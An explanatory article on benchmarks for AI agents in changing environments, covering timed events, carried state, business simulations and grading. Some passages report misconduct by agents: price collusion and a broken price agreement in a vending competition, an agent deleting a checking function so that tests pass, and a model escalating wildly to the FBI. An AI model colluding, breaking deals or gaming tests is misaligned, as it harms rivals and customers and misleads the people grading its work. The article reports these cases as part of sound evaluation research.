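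An event can happen *at a set time on a simulated clock*. Every type of action has a fixed duration, which the software adds to the clock. The event occurs in the first gap between actions after the clock reaches the scheduled time.

An event can also happen *at random under a seed*. After each step, it occurs with a set probability if its conditions hold.

The trigger determines which agents encounter the event. Suppose the clock starts at 10:00 and every action takes five minutes. A hasty agent searches, opens Alder's page and books, finishing at 10:15. A careful agent also opens the pages for Birch and Cedar, so its booking would finish at 10:25.

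| What makes Alder's last room sell | Hasty agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens Alder's page | Loses the room | Loses the room |
| The clock reaches 10:20 | Gets the room | Loses the room |
| A 20% chance after each step | Loses the room in 36% of runs | Loses the room in 59% of runs |

The action trigger is the best test of recovery, because both agents face the same problem. The clock rewards speed, as a real market does, but the hasty agent's pass doesn't show whether it could have handled the sale. The random trigger penalises agents that take more steps, and two agents with the same seed can get different results from it if other random draws occur in between. A designer can avoid the second problem by drawing the time of the sale from the seed before the run, then using the clock to trigger the sale at that time.

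### Putting events in order

Once Alder is full, none of the three hotels meets the traveller's requirements. To give the agent something to find, the designer could have Cedar cut its rate from €165 to €145 ten minutes after Alder sells out. Birch could also send an advertisement at 10:15 as a distraction.

Designers usually represent such a plan as a directed acyclic graph, in which each event is a point and an arrow means "must happen before". Here one arrow runs from Alder's sale to Cedar's rate cut, and the advertisement has no arrows. An event with several incoming arrows cannot occur until every event pointing to it has occurred. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop, because if the sale and the rate cut each had to happen after the other, neither could happen.

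The graph can also contain conditions. *ARE* (2025), Meta's paper on a platform for building changing environments, gives the example of a taxi cancellation that occurs only if the agent has booked a taxi.

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses similar dependencies in a simulated office. Each of its 50 scenarios puts two to six tasks with deadlines on one timeline. A meeting can interrupt the agent's work, and an agent that doesn't attend may miss a new assignment given only there. The best of ten models, GLM-5, completed 45% of the tasks. The score reflects both scheduling and the ability to find passwords, manuals and other information that the instructions leave out.

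### Announcing a change, hiding it or revealing part of it

In the version where another guest books Alder's last room, the agent opens the page and reads "1 double room left". Just afterwards, the software adds a reservation under another name, sets the stock to zero and records the change separately from the agent's own actions. The designer has to decide what to tell the agent about the change.

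Yang and colleagues distinguish loud, partial and silent events. In a loud event, the agent receives a message that Alder has sold out. In a partial event, the message might say only that availability has changed at one of the hotels, so the agent has to find out which. In a silent event, the agent receives no message and learns that Alder has sold out only when it reloads the page or its booking fails.

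The agent can notice a silent sale fairly easily because the booking fails, but a silent change of terms is harder to notice. If Alder withdraws free cancellation after the agent has read its page, the booking still goes through, and the agent gets no sign that it has broken one of the traveller's requirements.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in two simulated workplace tasks. In one, the agent booked a clinic appointment, and the location changed after the agent had seen it. In the other, the agent approved an insurance claim, and the policy's reimbursement limit changed. The change occurred in every condition, and the conditions differed only in the information shown before the final step.

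| Task | Model | Nothing shown | Reminder and link to the record | New value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance | Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The same model went from failing every clinic task to passing almost all of them because of one line on the confirmation page. A benchmark that doesn't disclose how it announces events therefore leaves out something that can matter more than the choice of model. (Sonnet's improvement was significant in its own planned test, but not after a correction for all twelve tests in the paper.)

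Opus 5 rechecked the insurance policy without being told to, perhaps because the instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval. The clinic instructions contained no such hint. Few people would reread a clinic's address they had seen minutes before, so failing to recheck it is weaker evidence of carelessness than failing to recheck the policy.

Kadu and colleagues also check each event before testing any agent. The change must come after the agent has seen the old value, because otherwise the agent has no outdated information to catch. It must happen only once and leave other records unchanged. They then run two scripts through the task, one that gets the new value and must pass, and one that relies on the old value and must fail.

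Even so, some runs may never trigger the event. Kadu and colleagues replaced such runs in the clinic task and counted them as failures in the insurance task. Suppose an agent triggers the event in seven of ten runs and handles it correctly every time. It scores 100% under the clinic rule and 70% under the insurance rule, so a designer should choose the rule before seeing any results.

The timing of information also matters. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent delegates work to other agents and receives their results either in batches or as they come in, while it continues working. All nine agents tested did worse when results arrived during their work, with an average success rate of 26.0%, compared with 29.7% for batches. Some finished before using results they needed.

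### Gaia2 and ARE

Gaia2, from Meta, is the most fully developed benchmark of this kind. Its scenarios take place on a simulated smartphone with 12 applications, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and taxis. The agent uses these applications through 101 tools. The phone has ten versions, each belonging to a different fictional user and holding 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other content, not counting files.

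People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five capabilities:

- **Execution:** making many changes in the right order, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under.
- **Search:** combining facts from several applications.
- **Ambiguity:** noticing that a request is contradictory or impossible and telling the user.
- **Adaptability:** changing a plan when, for example, a friend suggests another time.
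- **Time:** acting at the right moment, such as ordering a taxi if nobody has replied after three minutes.

Froger and colleagues then took 160 of these scenarios and altered them in two ways, which brings the total to 1,120. The Noise version adds random tool failures and irrelevant messages. In the Agent2Agent version, other agents control the applications, and the main agent has to ask them for what it needs. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without noise, 23.8% at the standard level and 8.1% at the highest.

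Gaia2 runs on ARE, which treats everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, as a time-stamped event. The designer can schedule an event at a fixed time or relative to another event. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the user's father. The agent asks the mother in a chat, but she replies by email, so an agent that watches only the chat misses the answer.

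The clock runs while the model is thinking and stops when the agent has reported back and is waiting for the user. If the agent chooses to wait, the software jumps from one event to the next, so several simulated hours can pass in minutes. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) explains how developers can add their own timed events, such as an email that arrives after two minutes.

ARE has three levels of notification. At the lowest, the agent receives only messages from the user. The middle level, which Gaia2 uses by default, adds notifications of new emails and chat messages, and of changes to orders, taxis and the calendar. The highest also covers new products and discounts. One task in the Time category is to buy red running shoes as soon as they become available in size 6. At the default level the agent isn't notified of new stock, so it has to keep checking the shop.

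### Gaia2 scores by capability

When Gaia2 appeared in September 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, averaging 42.1% across the benchmark's seven parts. It scored 35.4% on Noise and 17.9% on Agent2Agent. It is still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, but the latest submission there also dates from September 2025.

Yang and colleagues report scores for several newer models on the five original capabilities. The first column of scores in the table below averages those five for every model, so GPT-5 (high) has 48.2% instead of 42.1%.

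| Model | Average of five | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0% | 39.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6% | 57.9% | 59.8% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2% | 69.2% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.5% | 71.2% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 52.0% | 78.6% | 92.8% | 40.6% | 45.9% | 2.1% |
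| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 79.4% | 96.2% | 46.9% | 55.0% | 4.4% |

Search is nearly solved, and the best Adaptability score has risen by almost 17 points since GPT-5. Time scores have barely changed, and GPT-5.5 scored below the much older GPT-4o's 5.8%. The tasks can be completed, since the stored correct actions passed all 800 scenarios in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which packages many benchmarks in a common format. Neither Meta's leaderboard nor the newer table includes the current flagship models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

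### When thinking uses up the clock

The low Time scores are partly due to how fast companies serve their models. Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which generating a response took no simulated time. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

This makes the default score harder to reproduce. In Time scenarios, a scheduled action counts if it is no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. Suppose a model writes 1,500 tokens before it acts on a message that needs an immediate reply. At 50 tokens per second, this takes 30 seconds and the agent fails, but at 75 tokens per second, the same text takes 20 seconds and the agent passes. A second laboratory could therefore get a different score because the provider has bought new hardware or has fewer customers that day.

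Froger and colleagues keep outages and rate limits from affecting the results by simulating generation time. The software pauses the environment while it waits for the model, then moves the clock forward by the time the response took to generate. If a server is unavailable for 10 minutes and then answers in 12 seconds, the environment advances by only 12 seconds. Ordinary differences in generation speed still affect the score.

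They also tested whether the harness was to blame, since it allows only one tool call per step. Letting GPT-5 (low) make several calls at once saved an average of 207 seconds per Time scenario, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Even in instant mode, GPT-5 (high) failed almost two thirds of the scenarios, so speed is only part of the difficulty.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, offer a way to charge for thinking without measuring the servers. Their 50 tasks include live auctions, cinema bookings and video games. They ran six models under three clocks. The wall clock uses real response times, and the paused clock stops while the model thinks. The token clock charges for each token that the model generates, at a fixed rate:

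**delay in seconds = tokens generated / 64**

| Clock | Claude Opus 5 (high) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
| Token | 30% | 34% |
| Wall | 14% | 24% |

In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,501 tokens before its first move. This took 12.5 seconds in real time, so the model ran out of time. On the token clock, the same text takes 23.5 seconds, whichever server produces it.

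The drop from 70% to 30% for Opus 5 shows how much its long reasoning lowers its score at the assumed rate. The further drop to 14% reflects the actual service but is less certain because there are only 50 tasks. More reasoning can even lower a model's score. When Tang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Opus 5 from low to high, its score rose from 62% to 70% on the paused clock but fell from 44% to 30% on the token clock.

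However, the token clock depends on an arbitrary rate. At low effort, Opus 5 scored 30% when each second of simulated time allowed 32 tokens and 44% when it allowed 64. The clock also treats tokens from a small, fast model and a large, slow one as equal, and it can't be used to test services that don't report token counts. A company choosing a service for urgent work should still look at wall-clock scores. The paused and token clocks are more useful for comparisons that other laboratories can repeat, and the difference between a model's scores on the two shows how much it loses by thinking for too long.

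The simulated clock in DynaWeave counts only the fixed durations of tool calls. This makes it as repeatable as the paused clock, but a model can think for an hour before each action without penalty.

### Converting fixed tasks into changing ones

Writing changing scenarios by hand is slow because the designer has to work out the right response to every event. DynaWeave, by Yang and colleagues, automates much of this work. It starts from an existing task with its software and grader, and uses a language model to generate possible changes. The user might revise the request, a resource might become unavailable, or outside news, such as a typhoon warning at the destination, might affect the plan. The system turns each idea into a specific event with an effect, a trigger and a level of visibility, then arranges compatible events in a graph. It also adapts the grader to the events that occur.

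Several filters remove bad events. Automatic checks and a separate review test whether the software can carry out the event, whether its cause is plausible and whether it matters to the task. With all events switched off, the new grader must give the same results as the original one. In the strictest check, with events on, the solution to the original task must fail and an adapted solution must pass. For the hotel task, booking Alder would have to fail and booking Cedar at its new rate would have to pass.

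These filters mostly select events that force a change of plan, but many real changes don't require one. A model trained only on important events could learn to abandon a good plan whenever anything happens. Gaia2 tests for this by including distracting events.

The result was 2,095 scenarios across 36 environments, with 3,414 events in total. Yang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solve the scenarios, then trained three smaller models to imitate its successful runs. They tested the trained models on Gaia2 and two other benchmarks with changing conditions, CostBench and ToolMaze.

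| Model | CostBench tasks completed | ToolMaze overall score | Gaia2, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.00% → 70.34% | 18.5 → 23.5 | 0.4% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.41% → 90.81% | 26.3 → 30.0 | 3.3% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.76% → 92.39% | 30.6 → 32.3 | 4.6% → 8.5% |

Much of the 2B model's large improvement on CostBench may have little to do with adapting to change. The share of its tool calls that were invalid fell from 19.8% before training to 0.2% afterwards. It also improved on ToolMaze tasks in which nothing went wrong, from 42.5% to 53.3%. On the Adaptability and Time parts of Gaia2, it scored 0.0% both before and after training, and the 9B model reached only 2.1% and 1.0%, respectively. The training clearly taught the models to use tools better, but there is less evidence that it taught them to notice and respond to changes.

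A comparison with models trained on the same tasks without the events would help to settle this, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. They did leave out one type of event at a time while training the 4B model on 1,048 runs. The model completed 87.1% of CostBench tasks when trained on all three types, but only 50.4% when trained without changes to the user's request, which is worse than before any training. So the type of event seems to matter, although the sets of runs may also have differed in other ways.

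### CostBench, ToolMaze and ClawMark

In CostBench, an agent plans trips using tools that have different costs. During a task, the costs, the user's preferences or the available tools can change, and the agent has to find a new plan that is still cheap. Success rates no longer distinguish the best models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 95.0% of the tasks and GPT-4o completed 90.3%, but GPT-5.5 matched the cheapest possible plan while GPT-4o spent well above it.

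ToolMaze breaks the agent's tools. A failure can be temporary or permanent, and the tool either reports an error or silently returns wrong data, so the benchmark directly tests the effect of a failure's visibility. GPT-5.5 completed 70.0% of the tasks when nothing failed, 67.3% when tools reported temporary errors and 16.8% when tools temporarily returned wrong data. Retrying often works after an error message, but an agent that doesn't suspect the data has no reason to retry.

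ClawMark spreads changes over a longer period. Updates from outside arrive during several simulated days of office work, so the agent has to check whether what it learned on Monday is still true on Wednesday. ToolMaze is better for testing recovery from faults, and CostBench is better for testing whether an agent replans economically.

### Events with nobody behind them

In each of these designs, the events or the rules for them exist before the run begins. In Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios, the friend's reply is a fixed text. While developing and validating scenarios, Froger and colleagues send it only if the agent's work so far has passed the check. A thoughtful invitation gets the same reply as a curt but acceptable one.

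An action trigger responds to a single tool call and ignores the agent's strategy, though it can look like a reaction. The guest takes Alder's last room whether the agent has offered the hotel a deposit or only looked at the page. A real guest might give up the room in return for an upgrade at Cedar, and a real hotel might hold it for ten minutes if the agent asked. A scheduled sale allows neither, so the benchmark can't show which agents would have thought to try these options.

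A model trained in this environment can also learn bad habits from predictable events. If Alder's room always sells when the agent opens the page, the model could learn to book straight from the search results without reading the cancellation terms. The designer can discourage this by varying the trigger across seeds, adding runs in which nothing happens, and giving some hotels unsuitable terms.

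To test whether an agent can influence the other guest, the designer needs to combine an outside event with a responder. The seed could fix when the guest arrives and the lowest offer they would accept for the room. A rule-based program could decide how they answer the agent. The guest would arrive at the same time in every run with that seed, but the agent's offer would determine who gets the room.

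## Carrying the results of earlier actions into later tasks

An agent can make its own later work harder. If it spends too much on a traveller's first trip, it can't afford the second. A benchmark shows such effects only if the money, files and reservations that one task leaves are still there when the next task begins.

The designer of a series of related tasks can start each task by resetting the environment to a reference state, which contains the correct results of all the earlier tasks, or by using carried state, which is whatever the agent left behind. For example, if the tasks are to book two trips from one budget, resetting to a reference state gives every agent enough money for the second trip, even if it overspent on the first.

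### What an early failure costs over ten tasks

Suppose a series has ten tasks. An agent solves each task 90% of the time if all its earlier tasks succeeded, and 50% of the time after any earlier failure. With resets, it solves 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 tasks on average.

With carried state, task i starts from a clean state only if the agent solved all i − 1 tasks before it, which has probability 0.9^(i−1). The chance of solving task i is therefore

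**0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9^(i−1)**

This falls from 90% on the first task to 65% on the tenth, and the ten chances add up to about 7.6 tasks.

A second agent solves 95% of tasks from a clean state and, like the first, 50% after a failure. It averages 9.5 solved tasks with resets and 8.6 with carried state. Carrying state doubles its lead over the first agent, from 0.5 tasks to 1.0, because it fails less often and so loses fewer later tasks to the effects of earlier failures.

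A third agent solves 90% of tasks from a clean state but is less affected by earlier failures, solving 80% of tasks after one. It averages 9.0 tasks with resets and 8.7 with carried state. It scores half a task lower than the second agent with resets, but about the same with carried state. Resets hide the ability to recover, which may matter a great deal to someone who wants an agent to work unattended for a month.

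### The same milestones in isolation and in sequence

SWE-Milestone, which Deng and colleagues first released as EvoClaw, makes this comparison on real software. For each of seven open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn, they grouped the changes between two releases into milestones. Each of the 98 milestones is a coherent piece of new functionality and becomes available once the agent has submitted its prerequisite milestones.

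The agent works on one copy of the code throughout. At each submission, the software copies the code into a separate container and runs the tests there, so grading doesn't interrupt the work. The agent can't revise a submission, but it can still fix the code in later submissions.

Agents scored above 80% when they did the milestones in isolation and at most 38.03% when they did the same milestones in sequence. In the isolated condition, the agent receives the project's code with all earlier changes correctly in place. The gap was largest on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in isolation and 21.1% in sequence. All the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, which may do better in both conditions.

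The isolated score is high partly because annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone alone and added missing details to the specifications until leading models reached 80–90%. This is a reasonable way to remove impossible tasks, and the agents working in sequence received the same specifications. But the 80% doesn't show how well agents handle typical software work.

The gap also has more than one cause. In sequence, the agent keeps a single long conversation, which its harness sometimes has to shorten, so the agent may forget things as well as inherit faulty code. The long conversation also helps, because the agent already knows the code. In the first half of a sequence, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns for this reason than on the same milestones in isolation.

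Performance can fall in a lasting environment even when agents inherit no faults from earlier tasks. In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) gave agents many office tasks at once in one continuous session with shared files. One agent completed 16.7% of the tasks when it had 12 and 8.7% when it had 46. They attribute the decline to crowded memory and confusion between tasks. The evidence is thin, since 16.7% of 12 is two tasks and 8.7% of 46 is four, but the other two agents tested also declined.

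### Why features keep arriving while regressions pile up

Deng and colleagues score each milestone on two quantities. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls when old tests stop working:

**precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)**

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Suppose a milestone has 17 new tests, about the average, and the agent makes 15 of them pass, for a recall of 88%. If no old tests fail, precision is 100% and the score is 94%. If 30 old tests fail because of a fault from three milestones ago, precision is 16/46 = 35% and the score drops to 50%, although the agent built the new feature equally well.

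Over a whole sequence, cumulative recall rises almost linearly, so agents keep adding features at a fairly steady rate, but cumulative precision soon levels off. Scores on the same milestones keep rising steadily when agents attempt each one in isolation, which rules out the simple explanation that later milestones are harder.

The difference makes sense because the agent gets a specification of what to build at every milestone but isn't told which old functions have stopped working. It also has far more existing behavior to preserve than new behavior to add, since an average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If a fault isn't repaired, the tests it breaks keep failing at every later milestone.

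Deng and colleagues studied how faults spread by following each broken test through the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 until the agent repaired it or the run ended. Inherited failures made up a growing share of all failures as the work went on, and some faults prevented later tests from running. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones, and most of the completed ones came early in the sequence.

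### Code that passes its tests but gets harder to extend

Tests don't detect all the damage. In one SWE-Milestone task, an agent had to make a command-line program reject a "break" instruction outside a loop. It suppressed the error message throughout the program and deleted the function that checked for loops. The tests still passed because of a second check elsewhere in the code, but anyone who later needed the deleted function would have to write it again.

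Orlanski and colleagues designed SlopCodeBench to measure this kind of decline. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints that each add new requirements. In one problem, the agent first writes a search tool for Python files. At the second checkpoint the tool must also handle JavaScript and C++, and at the fifth, Go, Rust and Java as well. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the structure itself.

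Each checkpoint starts in a fresh container with a new conversation, and only the agent's files carry over. An overly long conversation therefore can't hurt the agent's performance, though it might in SWE-Milestone.

Some earlier benchmarks replace the agent's code with a reference solution between steps. Orlanski and colleagues argue that this removes the effect they want to measure. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of its search tool should have trouble adding JavaScript. If it instead receives a reference solution with a separate module for each language, it only has to add two modules and benefits from a design it didn't make.

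This is a good argument against using only the reference solution. But a designer can measure how much harm the agent's own code did by running each checkpoint from both that code and the reference solution, as Deng and colleagues do. SlopCodeBench does not make this comparison. The share of its checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests, which cover functions stated in the specification, fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, but some of that decline may reflect harder requirements.

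The benchmark reports several scores for the same work. GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models under strict scoring, passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1%, and all the new and old tests at 14.8%. No model completed a problem without failing a test.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each new "if" adds to it. Every function receives a mass:

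**mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)**

Erosion is the share of the total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, nine functions of complexity 4 with 16 lines each have a combined mass of 144. If the same code also has one function of complexity 20 with 100 lines, that function has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/344 = 58%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' trajectories (each is one agent's path through one problem), compared with 53% of 473 public code repositories. It also rose about five times as fast per agent checkpoint as per repository commit, though this comparison is rough because a checkpoint always adds a substantial feature, while a commit may change a single line.

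Rising erosion had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint, and a small one (0.17) with what the next checkpoint cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed under strict scoring also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The problems have at most eight checkpoints, so the benefits of tidier code might appear only in longer projects.

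### Running a business for months

In a business simulation, money, stock and unanswered emails carry over from day to day. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined sales. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

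Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished five runs with an average of $2,218, but its worst run ended with only $476. A person who tried the task once ended with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock and average daily sales, and wrote to a supplier to change an order because money was short.

In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. Its attempts to stock the machine failed, and it sent urgent emails to an executive team that didn't exist. It then declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee continued. If the simulation had reset each morning, the misread delivery would have cost one day's sales. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up.

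The successor covers a full simulated year and adds suppliers that work against the agent's interests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The benchmark's main score is the average of five runs. Slides from its maker, Andon Labs, show that a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for a typical coding benchmark (AI Engineer, 2026). They also show GPT-5.5 overtaking Claude Fable 5 late in the simulated year, so a simulation that ended before then would have ranked the two models the other way round.

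*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a larger business, with 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, for 180 simulated days, starting with ¥40,000. Orders take three days to arrive, each visit to a machine costs ¥35, and unsold goods expire. The other parties are simpler, since a formula based on real sales records determines what customers buy and there are no suppliers to bargain with. This makes the benchmark a fairly direct test of how an agent handles the results of its own decisions.

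Each model ran three times in the same world with the same seed. A rule-based program that restocks according to recent sales also ran, using three different seeds.

| Agent | Average final assets | Standard deviation | As share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | ¥309,350 | ¥34,090 | 11.0% |
| Rule-based program | ¥208,730 | ¥2,260 | 1.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥148,430 | ¥16,700 | 11.3% |
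| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ¥133,920 | ¥27,200 | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | ¥103,040 | ¥11,330 | 11.0% |
| Kimi K3 | ¥91,520 | ¥41,750 | 45.6% |

The program makes no random choices, so the small spread in its results suggests that luck with customers matters little, at least for a steady strategy. The models' results varied ten to forty times as much, even with the same seed. Most of that variation must come from the models' own decisions, whose effects build up over the 180 days and change later sales.

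With three runs each, these standard deviations are rough, but some differences are still clear. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the program, and none of the other 12 model runs did. But GLM and DeepSeek are less than one standard error apart.

The effects of decisions accumulate over a run. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. It ordered 80 more units of one of these products when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse, costing about ¥65 a day in rent. In 13 of the 15 model runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues caution that weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

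### How agents treat rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, another version from Andon Labs, several agents run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 traded for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. The agents began to coordinate prices when they learned that their machines would compete on the same San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182.

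This behaviour could not have appeared in a benchmark with one agent and isolated tasks. Fixing prices requires a rival who can agree, and breaking the agreement can hurt the agent only if the rival can respond later. Similarly, an agent that lies to a supplier to get a discount loses nothing if the simulation ends with the sale, but if it continues, a supplier that remembers the lie could refuse the next order.

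The final balance doesn't distinguish between profits from good management and profits from price-fixing, so a designer who cares about conduct has to record it separately. The balance also depends on who the rivals are. If a model that undercut everyone replaced Kimi K3, Opus 5 would probably earn less without being any worse at running a business. Keeping the same rivals in every test would make scores more comparable, as long as those models remain available.

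### Tools and rules that change between tasks

In a real job, the software and rules can change between tasks, and notes that helped an agent last month can mislead it today. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReScopeBench to study this. It has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration. The tasks form series of 16 to 32, with 26 unannounced changes between them. A change might move a delivery folder, for example, but leave the delivery policy as it was.

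Every model goes through each series twice, with the same starting state, tasks and changes. It keeps its notes and history between tasks the first time, while the second time the software deletes them after each task. The application's data carry over in both cases, so the comparison mainly measures the value of the agent's notes. Limits on certain operations stop the agent from rediscovering everything for each task.

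Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 models, averaged 81% with notes and 26% without them. With notes, it scored only 50% on the first task affected by a change. After that task, its notes contained 38% of the information that needed updating, and no other model recorded more.

Huang and colleagues also looked at cases where an agent had correctly recorded the facts before they changed. Agents were slow to correct outdated notes, partly because some tasks didn't reveal what had changed. Over the first four affected tasks, the share of replacement facts in their notes rose from 21% to 65%. They kept 88–91% of the facts that were still true.

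*The World Won't Stay Still* describes a system for making larger changes. The system starts with a simulated online shop that has 51 tools and builds sequences of four versions, the first being the original shop. The second version adds a feature, such as payment by instalments, the third adds shortcuts, and the fourth removes some tools. The 50 sequences contain 200 versions and 3,000 tasks in total.

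GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 77% in the versions with shortcuts and 45% after tools had disappeared. In the last case it made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, because it kept calling tools that no longer worked. Giving agents records from earlier versions usually reduced tool calls but often lowered success too.

Each version has its own tasks, so some of the difference between 77% and 45% may be due to the tasks. ReScopeBench avoids this problem by using the same tasks in both conditions. The online shop also gives each task a fresh sandbox, so the agent's mistakes don't carry over to later tasks even though the software evolves. Both benchmarks are easy to repeat because their designers set all the changes before the first run.

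### One long run is one result

Carried state makes scores less precise. In the ten-task example, the number of tasks solved has a standard deviation of 0.9 with resets and 2.3 with carried state, because an early failure then lowers the chance of success on each later task. For the usual 80% chance of telling the 90% agent from the 95% agent, a designer needs 44 series per agent with resets and 73 with carried state, even though carried state doubles the difference between the agents' average scores.

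An AutoVend run covers 180 days but produces one final balance. SlopCodeBench reports a result at every checkpoint, but results from the same problem aren't independent. To estimate the margin of error, it is safer to average the results within each series first, then measure how much those averages vary. SWE-Milestone's overall score would then be based on seven averages, one for each project.

Comparing agents at a particular checkpoint is also difficult. By the fifth checkpoint, one agent may be extending 300 tidy lines of code and another 2,000 tangled ones. If the second agent fails, the result alone doesn't show whether it is worse at adding features or its own earlier code made the task harder.

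### Isolated scores and saved midpoints

A designer can partly answer this question by also running each task from the reference state. In the ten-task example, the agent solves 9.0 tasks in isolation and 7.6 in sequence, so the lasting effects of failure reduce its score by 1.4 tasks. Because the isolated tasks are independent, they can run at the same time, which makes them a quicker way to compare basic skill.

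SlopCodeBench grades the new requirements separately from the old ones. This needs no extra runs, but the agent is still working with its own earlier code. If an old fault stops the program from starting, all the new tests fail too. GPT 5.5's 28.1% for passing all the new tests therefore isn't comparable with the isolated scores of over 80% in SWE-Milestone, where the agent starts from clean code and can earn partial credit.

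The designer can also save the environment partway through a series and restart it from that point several times. Suppose the designer saves two series after the fifth task, one with no failures and one with a failure. The agent solves an average of 4.1 of the remaining five tasks when restarted from the series with no failures, and 2.5 when restarted from the one with a failure. About eight runs from each saved point would usually be enough to detect this difference, and each run is only half as long as a full series.

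A designer can also stop two agents midway and have each continue once from its own work and once from the other's. If both do better when they continue from agent A's work, A probably left things in a better state. If A does better than agent B from either midpoint, A is probably better at continuing existing work. SlopCodeBench would suit this test because only files pass from one checkpoint to the next. For Vending-Bench, the designer would also have to copy the clock, undelivered orders, emails and the agent's notes, and the second agent would have to treat the first agent's correspondence as its own.

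Runs restarted from a single midpoint show only what can happen after it. Ten runs that begin with an overfull warehouse can show how well an agent deals with excess stock, but not how often it would buy too much. The designer therefore needs midpoints from several independent runs, and should decide how to choose them before looking at the scores. Day 90 of the first five runs would be a fair choice, whereas picking the five worst warehouses would exaggerate the damage agents usually do.

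## Grading runs that take different paths

In the fixed hotel task, the grader's answer key contains only one reservation, at Alder for the nights of 12 and 13 March. Suppose the traveller writes during the run that the conference will start a day later, and asks for 13 and 14 March instead. The grader would then fail an agent that books the new dates at Alder and pass one that ignores the message and books the original dates.

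An outdated answer key can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose the message changing the dates arrives in 40% of runs. One agent always reads it and books the right nights 90% of the time, with or without a message. Another never reads messages and books the original nights 90% of the time. The first agent's true success rate is 90%. The second's is 54%, because the original nights are right only in the 60% of runs without a message. Under the outdated key, the first agent scores 54% and the second scores 90%.

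Designers have several alternatives, and each leaves something out.

| Grader | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state comparison | Database or files at the end | Broken rules and false statements along the way |
| Check on each change | Every action that alters the environment | Good solutions that use different actions |
| Rules that change with events | Requirements in force during that run | Mistakes in the revised rules |
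| Accumulated total | Money or another sum at the end | How the agent obtained it |
| Judgement by a model or person | A record of the run | Whatever the record omits or the judge overlooks |

### Comparing final states

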